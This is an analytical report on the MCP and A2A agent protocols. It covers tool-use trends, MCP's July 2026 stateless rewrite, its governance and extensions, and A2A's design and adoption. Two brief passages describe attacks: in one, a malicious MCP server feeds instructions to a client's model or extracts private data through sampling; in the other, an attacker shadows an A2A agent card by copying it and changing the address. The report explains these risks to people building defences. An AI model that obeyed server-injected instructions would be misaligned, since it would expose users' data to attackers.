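A bigger problem is that Stein counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose 100 people download a weather server with two reading tools, and another 100 download a browser server with five reading tools and fifteen that click, type or submit. Stein's method counts 200 uses of perception tools for the weather server, and 500 uses of perception tools and 1,500 of action tools for the browser server. Action tools then make up 68 percent of use, although half the downloads were of a server that only reads. The figure would be the same if everyone with the browser server used only its reading tools.

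Thirteen servers account for 79 percent of all downloads from npm, so misclassifying one popular browser server could move the total by several points. Downloads were still concentrated in December 2026, when AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) found that ten servers had 77 percent of the downloads among its top 200.

The starting figure of 27 percent is also weak because it is based on few downloads. As late as January 2025, the servers in the study had only about 80,000 downloads a month, against 14 million in February 2026. Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for the older servers and February 2026 for the rest. His trend therefore shows people moving from some servers to others, but does not capture servers that started with tools for reading and later added tools that act.

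Stein's data leaves out private servers, which many companies build for their own staff and never publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer tunnels that connect their models to a server inside a company's network without exposing the server to the internet. The data also leaves out servers hosted online and the ready-made connectors in chatbots such as Claude. Stein suggests that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, and that private systems may contain tools with higher stakes. But an employer might well let an AI system search the company's files long before letting it change them. Nobody has published figures that settle whether private servers lean towards tools that read or tools that act.

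The rise in action tools is probably real, since it also appears among company-published servers and fits what the AI companies were selling. The exact figure of 65 percent is less certain because it is based on the tools available on the servers people downloaded, not on how often those tools were used. The share of calls that change something could be far lower.

### Did MCP cause the shift?

One explanation for the rise is that developers expect agents to use MCP's connectors, so they build tools for acting, leaving less and less that other systems can use. Another is that people want to hand over work, and this demand produces both the agents and the tools. In that case, MCP only carries the messages, and another format would have carried much the same ones.

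Action tools grew from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. MCP's format can't by itself explain this shift, because it handled reading and acting alike at both dates. But models became much better at long tasks over that period, which made action tools more worth installing.

Browser control also fits the demand explanation better. A browser tool operates websites designed for human visitors, so the owner of an online shop doesn't have to build anything for an agent to use the site. The tool that contributed most to the rise in action therefore added little software that only agents can use. A single browser server also gives agents access to much of the web, and a competitor could replace it more easily than a thousand separate connectors.

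Even the narrower servers are often built on older interfaces, which would remain if agents fell out of use. Google built its MCP servers on programming interfaces that ordinary software already used. Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe a server that connects agents to robots running the Robot Operating System, with no changes to the robots' own code.

Newer features that go beyond single tool calls are the best evidence that connectors are becoming more like agents. In November 2026, Claude began to support skills from MCP servers. A skill is a set of written instructions for a longer job, which the model loads when needed. According to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), Shopify's skill helps Claude design and update an entire online store. Another feature, tasks, lets Claude hand a long job to a server and collect the result later. Anthropic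 writes that Claude can now work with a server "more like it works with another agent".

These features are optional, and a server that offers them can still answer a plain tool call. But an owner with limited time may put the important knowledge about a product into a skill for running it and leave the individual tools with thin descriptions. A system that is used only to look up a fact from that product may then be worse off.

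Demand could have started the shift towards tools that act, and network effects could now be keeping it going. A company that uses an agent to pay its bills gives suppliers a reason to build payment servers. Each new payment server makes the agent more useful to the next company, but adds nothing to a system that only makes predictions.

Comparing tools on MCP servers with tools that companies connected to their models without MCP could help separate the two explanations. If action tools rose just as fast in the second group, the protocol probably didn't cause the shift. Stein measured tools on MCP servers and has no such comparison group. For now the demand explanation looks stronger, mainly because the format treats reading and acting alike and because so much of the growth came from browsers. That doesn't much help someone who wants to replace agents, because customers who want their bills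 paid would turn down a system that can't pay them, with or without MCP.

### What another system could take over

A replacement for today's agents would use some of this software and would not need the rest. Replacing one company's agent with another's is fairly easy, at least at the level of the connector. PostHog, which makes analytics software for websites and apps, publishes the share of calls to its MCP server that come from each AI company's models. In one week of autumn 2026, its *MCP leaderboard* showed Anthropic's models making 64.8 percent of the calls, OpenAI's 32.1 percent and xAI's 2.1 percent. The figures rely mostly on callers reporting their own model, but rival companies' models clearly use the same server.

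The table sorts what people have built by who else could use it. It is an inference from how MCP works.

| What people have built | Another company's agent | A system that only reads |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and the access they give | Yes | Yes, to read |
| Tool descriptions and schemas | Yes | Yes, for tools that read |
| Sign-in and access rules | Yes, with new approval | Yes, with new approval and fewer permissions |
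| Action tools | Yes | No |
| Skills | If it supports them | Only parts about finding or interpreting information |
| Long-running tasks | If it supports them | Only tasks that return information |

Access may be the most valuable part. AI can easily write the code for a connector, but it can't make a hospital or a bank agree to open its records. Once an organization has decided which data outside software may see, set up a server and had its security staff check it, a predictor could benefit from that work.

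Schemas save less effort, since the developer of a predictor would still have to decide which tools the host should call for which questions.

Authorization carries over less completely. PostHog reports that 84 percent of sign-ins to its server use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access without giving it a password. Most of the rest use a personal key. An OAuth permission normally belongs to one application, so a replacement needs its own, though it can use the same sign-in page and rules. Anthropic lets an administrator approve a connector once for the whole organization, and staff get access through the groups they already belong to. In a large company, a replacement that supported the same arrangement would need one new approval from the administrator rather than one from every employee. A predictor should also be easier to approve than an agent, because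 it doesn't need permission to change anything.

The two kinds of replacement differ most for action tools. A rival agent can use the shop's cart as soon as it has permission. A predictor could use the same server to check prices and estimate whether an order will arrive by Friday, but it couldn't place the order. That hardly matters for a few toner pads, but a company that relies on thousands of automatic orders a day would have to hire people or write new software to place them, which would add to the cost of switching.

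Skills fall somewhere in between. Shopify's instructions for rebuilding a store would be mostly useless to a system that can't edit one. But Atlassian, which makes software for planning and tracking work, supplies a skill that helps Claude analyze what an organization is doing. That skill might be nearly as useful to a non-agentic language model that could load it as it is to an agent.

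## The July 2026 rewrite of MCP: how hard the standard is to change

A format is badly locked in when its maintainers can't change it without leaving users behind. The MCP release of July 28, 2026 was a test of this, because the maintainers removed the opening exchange that every connection had used since 2024. Anthropic counts it as the fifth release of the specification, and the maintainers call it the largest revision since launch.

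### One request instead of a conversation

Under the previous version, from November 2025, a program that wanted the forecast for Oslo first had to introduce itself:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json

{"method": "initialize", "id": 1, "jsonrpc": "2.0",
 "params": {"clientInfo": {"name": "weather-app", "version": "1.0"},
            "capabilities": {}, "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25"}}
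```

The server replied with its own details and could add a session ID. The client confirmed that it was ready, then sent the actual question with the ID attached:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Session-Id: 5c1e-77ab

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_forecast", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo"}}}
```

The new version needs only one request:

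```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Name: get_forecast
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_forecast", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo"},
            "_meta": {
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
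```

The lines above the braces are HTTP headers, which machines along the route can read without opening the message. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client now sends with every request the details it used to give once. To find out a server's features in advance, a client can send a new request, `server/discover`, which every server must answer.

Operators wanted the change because sessions made it hard to run a busy service on many machines. A load balancer passes each request to any free machine, but often only one machine stored a given session. With ten machines, a request sent to a random one would then fail nine times in ten. Operators therefore had to route each client back to the same machine every time, or make all the machines share one store of sessions. Google (2026) describes this as "a hard wall" that its engineers hit when they ran MCP servers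 in the cloud. Google, the AI company Hugging Face and others founded the working group that designed the replacement.

Some operators had avoided the problem by keeping no sessions. The opening exchange was compulsory, but *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) points out that each developer could choose whether to use sessions. Supabase's server worked without them, but it couldn't easily ask the user to confirm something in the middle of a call, because the old version held a connection open while the server waited for the answer.

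In the new version, the server sends its question with a `requestState`, a block of text containing whatever it needs to resume the job. The client then repeats its request with the answer and that block attached, so any of the ten machines can pick up the work. The maintainers call this pattern multi round-trip requests. According to the release candidate announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), a server may now ask something only while it is working on a client's request. Earlier versions recommended this but did not require it.

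Services that need to keep data between calls now give the client a handle, such as a shopping basket's reference number, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument. The maintainers found that this often works better than a hidden session, because the handle is visible to the model, which can use it with several tools. For a single lookup, a plain script now sends one message instead of three.

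### What the change cost

The proposal to make each request stand alone is dated June 18, 2025, in the Model Context Protocol project's index, so the change took thirteen months to be released. The maintainers locked the release candidate, a near-final version for testing, on May 21, 2026, and gave developers ten weeks to try it. They had allowed 14 days for the November 2025 release, according to Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release*. The four main developer kits, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, supported the new version the day it came out.

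OpenTweet, a company that runs a server commercially, writes in *Migrating an MCP server to the 2026-07-28 spec* (2026), "Your tool code survives. Your transport layer does not." The transport layer is the code that sends and receives messages. The developer of a server that produces PDF invoices also had to migrate. dougwalseth's *Every breaking change in the July MCP spec, and how to migrate* mainly warns that any server that stores data under session IDs will break.

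Servers that keep no state between requests needed little change. Shortly before the release, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) expected most lookup servers to need only modest updates. It advised a broader review for servers that depend on sessions, an open browser or long-running work. Madabhushi (2026), in *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?*, calls the migration "mostly mechanical" and thinks the harder question is where an application should now keep its state. A non-agentic predictor would rely mostly on lookup servers, so the part of MCP it needs was also the easiest to migrate.

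The rewrite also creates a problem for action tools. If a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client can no longer resume it and has to send the request again. Repeating a forecast lookup is harmless, but repeating a payment might charge the customer twice unless the developer has built in a check for duplicates. InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026) reports that the new version leaves such checks, along with retries and memory, to other layers of the software.

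The old and new versions are also incompatible. In *MCP is going stateless, and the upgrade breaks in both directions*, Priyadarshini (2026) concludes that supporting both is the only way to migrate. The developer kits hide much of the incompatibility. By default, a server built with the new TypeScript kit answers both kinds of request, and a client built with it tries the new method first and falls back to the old one.

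Four months after the release, Tiwari (2026), in *Migrate to the MCP 2026-07-28 Spec*, found that most of the trouble came from servers whose owners had switched off the old version. Many clients had not upgraded, including internal tools that nobody had touched and desktop programs whose users never update, so they got errors from these servers. Tiwari advises owners to count the old-style requests and keep answering them until hardly any arrive.

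An earlier, smaller change gives some idea of how long that could take. In March 2025 the maintainers deprecated MCP's first method of connecting over the internet. A year later, Bloomberry (2026) found that 93 percent of the servers it surveyed used the newer method and 7 percent still used the old one. Many of those servers were probably less than a year old and never had to migrate, so the share of older servers that switched is probably lower than 93 percent.

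Rapid growth makes a format easier to change, because much of the software that will depend on it doesn't exist yet. Downloads of MCP's developer kits rose nearly eightfold in the year to November 2026, so the breaking changes in July affected little software compared with what may depend on MCP in 2028. MCP's maintainers also had an advantage over the engineers behind IPv6, because they publish the kits that most programmers build on. Changing the internet's addresses meant persuading thousands of network operators to change their equipment.

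By this test, MCP's format was not badly locked in as of July 2026. The maintainers replaced a basic part of it, and the big operators adopted the change at once. But those operators had asked for the change, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon all stood to save money from it. A developer of non-agentic systems who wanted a breaking change of similar size would not have such support.

The new version does make things easier for newcomers. Simon Willison had tried about three times to write an MCP connector for Datasette, his program for publishing databases. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* (Willison, 2026), he says the new specification finally let him release one he was happy with, and that it greatly reduces the work of writing both clients and servers. He built three MCP projects that week, with an AI coding agent's help on at least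 one. The Datasette connector's three tools list the databases, describe their structure and run read-only queries, which is about what a predictor would need.

### Why sampling failed

The release also deprecated sampling, the feature that lets a server request output from the client's model. Sampling had been in the specification since November 2024, but few clients ever supported it. The Model Context Protocol proposal to retire it attributes this partly to the work required of client developers, whose software had to get a person's approval for each request, choose a model, guard against misuse and, after a later addition, let the model call tools in a loop. Server developers could get the same result by paying a model provider directly. Sampling also let a malicious server feed instructions to the client's model or extract private data.

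The evidence is thin that features which assume an agent on the other side don't last, since the same proposal also retired two features that need no model. One, called roots, let a client specify which folders a server should work in. The other let servers send log messages to the client. Few clients supported roots either, and ordinary logging software already did the job of the logging feature.

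Sampling seems to have failed more because of a network effect within the standard. Server developers can't rely on a feature that most clients lack, so few servers use it, and client developers then have little reason to build it. This cycle is harder to break when the feature requires more work from the other side. Tools avoided it because calling one takes a single short message. If this is right, the parts of MCP that everyone supports will tend to be the ones that require little work, and those are the parts that a system without goals can use.

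Developers who relied on sampling have to find another way to reach a model. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* notes that sampling let a server use a model without a contract, an access key or a bill. Whoever builds the server now has to arrange all three. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, still praised the feature in November for keeping the host in charge of the model. When a server calls its own model, the host can't see the call. A predictor that treats the server's answer as evidence may then be relying on another model's guess, since a plain tool result need not show that a model produced it.

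Sampling stays in the specification until at least July 28, 2027. But Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a guide for Python programmers, warns that the old sampling call already fails on any connection that uses the new version, because the server can no longer send requests of its own. To use sampling on such a connection, a developer has to put the request inside a multi round-trip reply.

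### Who can change the standard

MCP belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which started in December 2025 as part of the Linux Foundation. It reported 305 member organizations by October 22, 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Anthropic is a platinum member, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The newest gold members include Ant Group, the Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation. Universities and public bodies mostly join as associate members, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did in 2026.

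Membership brings no vote on the specification, which is reserved for the Core Maintainers, a group of engineers that numbered nine in May 2026, by Digital Applied's count. Two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision. The Model Context Protocol governance page compares their role to a "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a common arrangement in open-source software. They also make the final decision on who becomes a Core Maintainer, under the Model Context Protocol project's rules for contributors. Soria Parra co-invented MCP at Anthropic, and Delimarsky worked there when he became a Lead Maintainer in April 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

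Xiong and colleagues, who mostly work at Microsoft, argue that the number of members matters less than having a neutral home for decisions about versions and changes. The foundation formally provides that home, but a company that wants to keep MCP from drifting towards Anthropic's needs has to trust two people with close ties to Anthropic. There is no sign so far that they have misused their veto, and Google's part in the July rewrite shows that other companies can get large changes adopted.

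Anyone can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol, but they normally have to persuade one of the project's working groups to sponsor it. A proposal that finds no sponsor within 180 days goes dormant. The proposer must also build a prototype that reviewers can run. The Core Maintainers then vote over seven days. More than half of the whole group must vote in favor, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. With nine maintainers, five votes would be enough.

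Removing a feature now takes longer. In 2025 the maintainers added a way to bundle several requests and removed it one release later, about three months on, with no warning period. Under the Model Context Protocol lifecycle policy, a feature must now stay deprecated for at least twelve months before the Core Maintainers can remove it. They can shorten this to ninety days if attackers are exploiting a security flaw, or someone has published one, and there is no other fix.

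The policy arrived in the same release that removed sessions outright, so sessions did not get the twelve months. The maintainers wrote of such breaks, "We don't intend for that to be the norm." The promise helps people who have already built on MCP, including anyone who connects a predictor to it. It also means that any features still missing for non-agentic systems will have to come as additions to the format.

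### Could a predictor's developer add to it?

The usual way to add to MCP is through an extension, an optional feature that a client and a server use only if both support it. A company can publish one under a web domain it owns without asking for permission. The following table is based on Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*.

| Status | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Private | A domain name |
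| Official, experimental | A working group or interest group to take it on |
| Official, beta | A version built into an official developer kit, and the Core Maintainers' approval |
| Official, stable | A second approval, a test, and a client and a server built independently that work together |
| Part of the core | A proposal to change the specification itself |

Suppose the developer of a predictor wants each tool result to include the time of the measurement, its margin of error and whether it came from an instrument or from another model. The developer could define an extension called `com.example/evidence` and have the client declare it in every request. Servers that support the extension would add the three facts, while others would send their usual result, which the predictor would use without them.

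Others couldn't stop this developer, but they wouldn't have to help. Extensions are off by default, and the people who run the developer kits choose which ones to support. A server's owner would have little reason to add margins of error for one small client. Sampling failed for the same reason, although a server could add three facts to a reply with far less work than sampling required of clients.

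In October 2025, six companies outside the MCP project launched the Ad Context Protocol, a standard for buying advertising that runs on top of MCP, according to PPC Land (2026). The advertising trade had large customers who wanted it. If enough research laboratories or hospitals used predictors, they might build a similar standard for predictors on MCP.

Official status would help an extension get adopted, because everyone who builds on MCP would see it. The group that works on labels for read-only tools seems like the natural one to handle a predictor's needs. If no working group covers an area, an interest group can form one, and the new group can then sponsor the proposal.

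A read-only extension is more likely to be delayed than refused. Although the foundation has "agentic" in its name, none of its rules require an extension to serve agents. A read-only one would threaten no member's business, and members such as a bank or a government standards institute might well want it. But the people who schedule reviews put proposals that match the roadmap first, and then go by the date each one was ready. Evidence for predictors isn't on the roadmap.

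### An ordinary web interface, or a standard for agents?

The maintainers published their current roadmap on August 22, 2026. According to the post introducing it, Model Context Protocol (2026), a server on the internet is now "no different from any other HTTP workload". The post also prioritizes messages for long-running agents and a way for agents to prove their identity. One can therefore read MCP's direction as making agents easier to replace or as locking them in.

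Most of what the July release did supports the first reading. Its headers also help a predictor, though the maintainers may not have intended this. The tool's name is now in a header, so a hospital could put a gateway in front of its server to let a predictor call three named tools and block everything else. This works even if the server's own read-only labels are wrong or missing. Servers must reject requests whose header and message name different tools, so a client can't get around the gateway by putting a harmless tool's name in the header. Somebody still has to decide which three tools are safe, but the hospital no longer depends on the server's developer to do it.

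*API Evangelist*, a blog about the interfaces that programs use to exchange data, also takes the first reading. *The MCP Roadmap Is An API Roadmap* (2026) argues that builders of ordinary web interfaces have worked on four of the roadmap's five priorities for a decade or more. The five are agent messaging, a single way of sending messages, agent identity, better basic features and better developer kits.

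Much of the agent messaging would also suit other software. The maintainers want servers to be able to notify clients of events, so that clients don't have to keep checking. This could alert an agent when a job finishes, or a flood predictor when a river gauge rises. The maintainers also want to move tasks, the feature for jobs that take minutes or hours, from an extension into the core specification. At present, a server can respond with a task only if the client has declared that it supports them. If tasks became compulsory, even a simple client would need code to wait and check back, which is a nuisance but can be done with a timer instead of an agent.

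The identity rules could change more. MCP's sign-in rules assume a person at a browser who approves access, and the maintainers want to cover programs that run in the cloud with nobody present. Most of the methods on their list verify a program or pass on a user's permission, regardless of what the program does. A predictor that runs every night must also sign in with nobody present, so it could use the same methods as an agent. It might benefit more than an agent, because one aim is to let a program pass on narrower permissions than its own, and a host could then give its predictor read-only permission.

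The updated roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026), mentions a way to prove that a human is present, an idea still under discussion. It would let servers tell interactive clients from unattended agents, which they can't reliably do now. This could work against predictors. If owners began to refuse unattended callers for fear of what agents might do, they would also shut out a predictor that runs on a timer, although it can't do the damage they fear.

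The first reading is more accurate about what the specification requires today, and the second describes where most of the new work is going. They don't conflict as long as the new features remain optional. It matters which of these features the maintainers move into the core, because a predictor's developer can ignore extensions but has to support whatever the core requires.

The maintainers have moved the target for the next release from December 2026 to March 30, 2027, according to the roadmap page updated on November 16, 2026. They are switching to a release every six months, and March will be the first on that schedule. The March release will come eight months after the July one, the same gap as between the previous two releases, so the delay doesn't show that MCP has become harder to change. New proposals for March need a decision by about mid-January, and later ones will have to wait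 for September.

The planned work includes a redesign of `tools/call`, the request that fetched the forecast for Oslo. When a server returns a result both as text and as labeled data, its developer doesn't know which one a given client will pass to the model. The maintainers want one clear contract. A predictor that takes numbers would benefit if labeled data became the rule, but would do worse if servers could send only text. The redesign could also be a harder test of the format than the July release, when server developers mostly kept their tool code and replaced the layer beneath it. Changing the shape of results could require changes to the tools themselves.

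## Agent2Agent: a standard written for delegation between agents

MCP normally connects an AI system to an ordinary program, while A2A is designed to connect two AI systems. One company's agent hands a job to another company's agent, which works out how to do it and reports back. The first stable version of the standard, 1.0, came out on March 12, 2026.

### One job from start to finish

To offer flight bookings over A2A, a travel company first publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes the service and how to reach it, normally at `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on its website. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to include eight fields.

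| Field | What it holds | Travel example |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | A name for people to read | Flight desk |
| `description` | What the service does | Finds and books flights |
| `version` | The service's own version | 2.1.0 |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Addresses, message formats and A2A versions, in order of preference | One address, A2A 1.0 |
| `capabilities` | Optional A2A features it supports | Live updates |
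| `defaultInputModes` | Kinds of data it accepts | Plain text |
| `defaultOutputModes` | Kinds of data it returns | Plain text, JSON |
| `skills` | Jobs it can do | Book a flight |

Each skill has an ID, a name, a description and some tags, and the company can add example requests. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) describes these examples as closer to product copy than to documentation, because other agents read the skills when they decide where to send work.

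A user asks a phone assistant for a flight to New York on Friday. The assistant reads the card, signs in using a method the card lists, and sends a message. The message has an ID, a role that marks it as coming from the client, and one or more parts, which can be text, files or structured data. In this case, one part holds the user's request in plain English. Unlike an MCP tool call, the message doesn't name a function or fill in a schema.

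The service can reply with a plain message or create a task. Booking a flight takes several steps, so it creates a task with an ID and starts work. When it finds that the departure city is missing, it changes the task's state to "input required" and attaches a question. The assistant asks the user and sends the answer, San Francisco, with the same task ID.

The service then needs payment, so it changes the state to "auth required" and explains why. The user pays on the travel company's own page, which keeps the card number away from the assistant. The service can then carry on without another message from the assistant. When it has booked the seat, it attaches the result to the task as an artifact, A2A's word for the output of a job:

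```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-418",
    "contextId": "trip-52",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
    "artifacts": [{
      "artifactId": "booking-1",
      "name": "Booking",
      "parts": [{ "data": { "from": "SFO", "to": "JFK", "priceUsd": 312 } }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The `contextId` groups tasks from the same conversation, so the assistant could include it when it asks for a seat on the flight home.

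By default, the assistant's request stays open until the task finishes or the service needs something. Ghumare considers this sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job. For longer jobs, the assistant can ask for an immediate reply and then check back periodically, keep a stream of updates open, or give the service an address for notifications.

A task can be in one of eight states, and a ninth value covers unknown cases.

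| State | Meaning | Final? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The service has acknowledged the job | No |
| Working | The service is doing the job | No |
| Input required | The service needs more information | No |
| Auth required | The service needs permission or a credential | No |
| Completed | The job succeeded | Yes |
| Failed | The job ended in an error | Yes |
| Canceled | The job stopped before it finished | Yes |
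| Rejected | The service decided not to do the job | Yes |

A client can ask the service to cancel a task, but the request may come too late. Once a task reaches a final state, it accepts no more messages, so a change to the booking would need a new task.

### What counts as an agent

The specification defines an A2A server as "an agent or agentic system", but it has no test for either. The protocol is designed on the assumption that the client can't see the service's model, memory, tools or plans. A service that looks up one row in a database and a service that runs a language model for an hour both comply if their replies fit the format.

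Some standard A2A examples need very little agency. In the specification's first worked exchange, a client asks about today's weather and gets back a completed task with a one-sentence forecast. Google Cloud's *开发 Agent2Agent 智能体*, a Chinese-language developer guide, builds a service that looks up exchange rates. The developer has to write an Agent Card and the code that handles tasks, but the language-model agent is optional. *A2A protocol*, a post on Google's developer forum, suggests that a booking service answer flight-status questions with a plain message if the lookup is fast, and create a task only if it is slow.

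A2A's promoters have a more ambitious aim. The project's introduction, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, says it should let AI agents collaborate "as agents, not just as tools". *Lesson 14*, a tutorial on agent protocols, explains that an A2A client hands over a goal and leaves the service to work out how to reach it. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, the client supplies the goal and the service supplies the affordances and the intelligence.

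The task states reflect this picture, since rejecting a job or asking for permission sounds like making a decision, but they also fit ordinary software. A2A's states would describe an office printer quite well, though nobody thinks a printer has goals. It accepts a document, prints it, stops when it runs out of paper, waits for someone to type a PIN, and refuses a paper size it can't handle.

### Binding rules and framing

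The binding rules are mostly procedural. A server must publish a card with at least one skill, check the caller's credentials and permissions, and reply with a task or a message. It must also support requests to fetch, list and cancel tasks. A service that sends only plain messages could presumably do this by returning an empty list to list requests and a "task not found" error to the others. The client must send the A2A version with each request. None of these rules requires a model, a goal or an action that changes anything.

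A few other points are recommendations. For example, an agent should return the results of a task as artifacts rather than messages, though it can reply with a plain message in a simple exchange that never becomes a task. A developer can ignore the language about autonomy, collaboration and delegation and still comply.

The specification is just as open about the client, which can be "an application or agent". In practice, a plain script would struggle, because the card gives the kinds of data a skill accepts, such as text or JSON, but doesn't list the inputs. A script's programmer can't tell from the card whether the booking service needs a date, an airport code or both, and the service may ask for what is missing in any wording. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare notes that A2A gives skills no formal meaning, so matching a job to a service takes either a language model or a handwritten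 routing table. A client that uses many services therefore more or less needs a language model, but the model doesn't have to be an agent.

MCP and A2A are about equally open in their binding rules, but whoever controls an MCP client controls each step, while an A2A client describes a job and the service picks the steps. MCP also has labels, though unreliable ones, for tools that only read, whereas an A2A Agent Card has no standard field that shows whether a skill changes anything. If a predictor's host asks the travel company whether there is space on the 9 a.m. flight, the booking agent might hold a seat. The host can't rule this out from the card, but the travel company can set separate permissions for each skill and give the predictor access only to the ones that answer questions.

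A service that hides its workings is easier to replace, because no client can come to depend on them. The travel company could swap one supplier's model for another and keep the same card, address and skills. The new model might ask its questions in a different order, which would break a script but not a client with a language model. The company could also put a non-agentic system behind a skill that only answers questions, but not behind the skill that books flights, because whatever is behind that skill has to buy the ticket.

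Two optional features could make it harder for newcomers to join. A card can mark an extension as required, and the server must then refuse any client that doesn't support it. If the largest services all required the same extension, a client without it would be of little use, even though the core standard was still open to everyone. Companies can also sign their cards. Ghumare advises clients to check these signatures because an attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, which is called shadowing. A signature doesn't show whether the signer deserves trust, so each client still has to decide which companies to deal with, and a new company would have to gain acceptance from many clients separately.

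### The break between versions 0.3 and 1.0

A2A's maintainers have already made one large breaking change. Ghumare writes that almost all the field-level details in the 2025 guides, including his own, are now wrong. Version 1.0 renamed the methods and the task states, replaced the card's single address with a list, and removed the `kind` label that earlier programs used to tell text from files. A program written for version 0.3 can't read the new messages unless the other side still supports the old ones.

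As with MCP, the developer kits make the change easier by supporting both versions. Servers also have to treat a request with no version number as 0.3. Even so, the JavaScript kit didn't fully support 1.0 until July 22, 2026, four months after the specification was final. Alibaba Cloud's *Third-party agent integration* tells developers to build to version 0.2.5, which is even older than 0.3. The maintainers have changed the format when they wanted to, but some large users have been slow to adopt the new versions.

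### Supporters and users

Google announced A2A on April 9, 2025, with more than 50 supporting organizations, and gave it to the Linux Foundation on June 23. The founding members included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Cisco, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. The Linux Foundation (2025) counted more than 100 supporting companies by then and promised that A2A would help with "mitigating vendor lock-in". In August 2025, IBM's competing standard, the Agent Communication Protocol, merged into A2A. The merger reduced the number of formats developers had to support, but it also removed an alternative to A2A.

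The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporters by April 9, 2026. A week later, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) reported "over 100 technology companies", perhaps because the two figures cover different things. When A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, on August 17, 2026, the announcement still gave the figure as "over 150".

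An organization can support a standard without running it, so these totals show goodwill more than use. GitHub stars have the same weakness. A2A's main project had more than 22,000 stars in April and about 25,000 in August.

Support from the big cloud companies means more, because they had to write code. Google, Microsoft and Amazon let customers run A2A services on their platforms. In April, Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announced support for the new version in the company's kit for building agents. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use the standard to connect work across their products. The Linux Foundation also reports that organizations in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT use A2A in live systems, but it doesn't name them or give the number of services or tasks.

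Someone could count part of this independently. Public cards normally sit at the same path on every website, so a program could visit a few million sites and see how many have one. The count would include abandoned demonstrations and miss every service inside company networks, where much of the business use probably is. There is no standard registry to check the count against.

Independent guides are more cautious than the foundation. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* describes adoption as "early but accelerating" and recommends treating A2A as optional for now. *A2A vs MCP*, an engineer's comparison, points out that agents in one codebase may not need A2A, because they can call each other as ordinary functions.

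If ten agents from ten companies all have to work together, A2A saves the companies from writing custom code for 45 pairs. But if one company builds all ten agents with the same software, they already need almost no custom connectors, and A2A mostly adds work. A2A is therefore most useful for connections between organizations, which are also the ones that one company can't easily change by itself.

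### A2A inside the phone

The best evidence of A2A becoming entrenched comes from Chinese phones. Huawei has made A2A the standard way for Celia, its HarmonyOS assistant, to communicate with agents inside apps. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists three uses: Celia can hand an app a long job, operate the app's screens through its agent, or ask it for recommendations that suit what the user is doing. A non-agentic assistant could take over the third use almost unchanged.

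Huawei launched HarmonyOS 6 in October 2025 with more than 80 of these agents and plans to help developers build 5,000, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei Launches HarmonyOS 6 With Over 80 AI Agents*. The previous version was on more than 23 million devices at the time. Some of the 5,000 may not use A2A, and not all will be agents in the sense used here, because Huawei lets developers build an "agent" in a workflow mode as well as in modes built around a language model. Developers must email Huawei and be approved before they can use the platform.

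Access to WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, is more valuable. The app has 1.4 billion users, according to *Tencent Is Working to Let Phone AI Assistants Trigger WeChat Calls, Messages* (Li, 2026). In June 2026, Tencent began to let phone makers' assistants send WeChat messages and start voice and video calls over A2A. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Honor was first, with Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo to follow gradually.

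Phone makers had tried to do this without Tencent's help, using assistants that read the screen and simulated taps, but WeChat blocked them. In December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a test phone whose assistant, Doubao, could operate other companies' apps. Many users soon reported that WeChat had logged them out, and Taobao, Alipay and two large banks began restricting the assistant too. Cheng's *WeChat opens the door to phone-based AI agents, on its own terms* describes the arrangement that replaced this. The assistant works out what the user wants and sends an instruction to WeChat's own agent, which carries it out in the background and returns the result. Both the user and WeChat have to authorize it.

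These first uses don't lock in agents as a design. Someone who says "call my sister on WeChat" has already chosen both the goal and the action, so a non-agentic assistant could send WeChat the same instruction using speech recognition, a contact list and a fixed rule.

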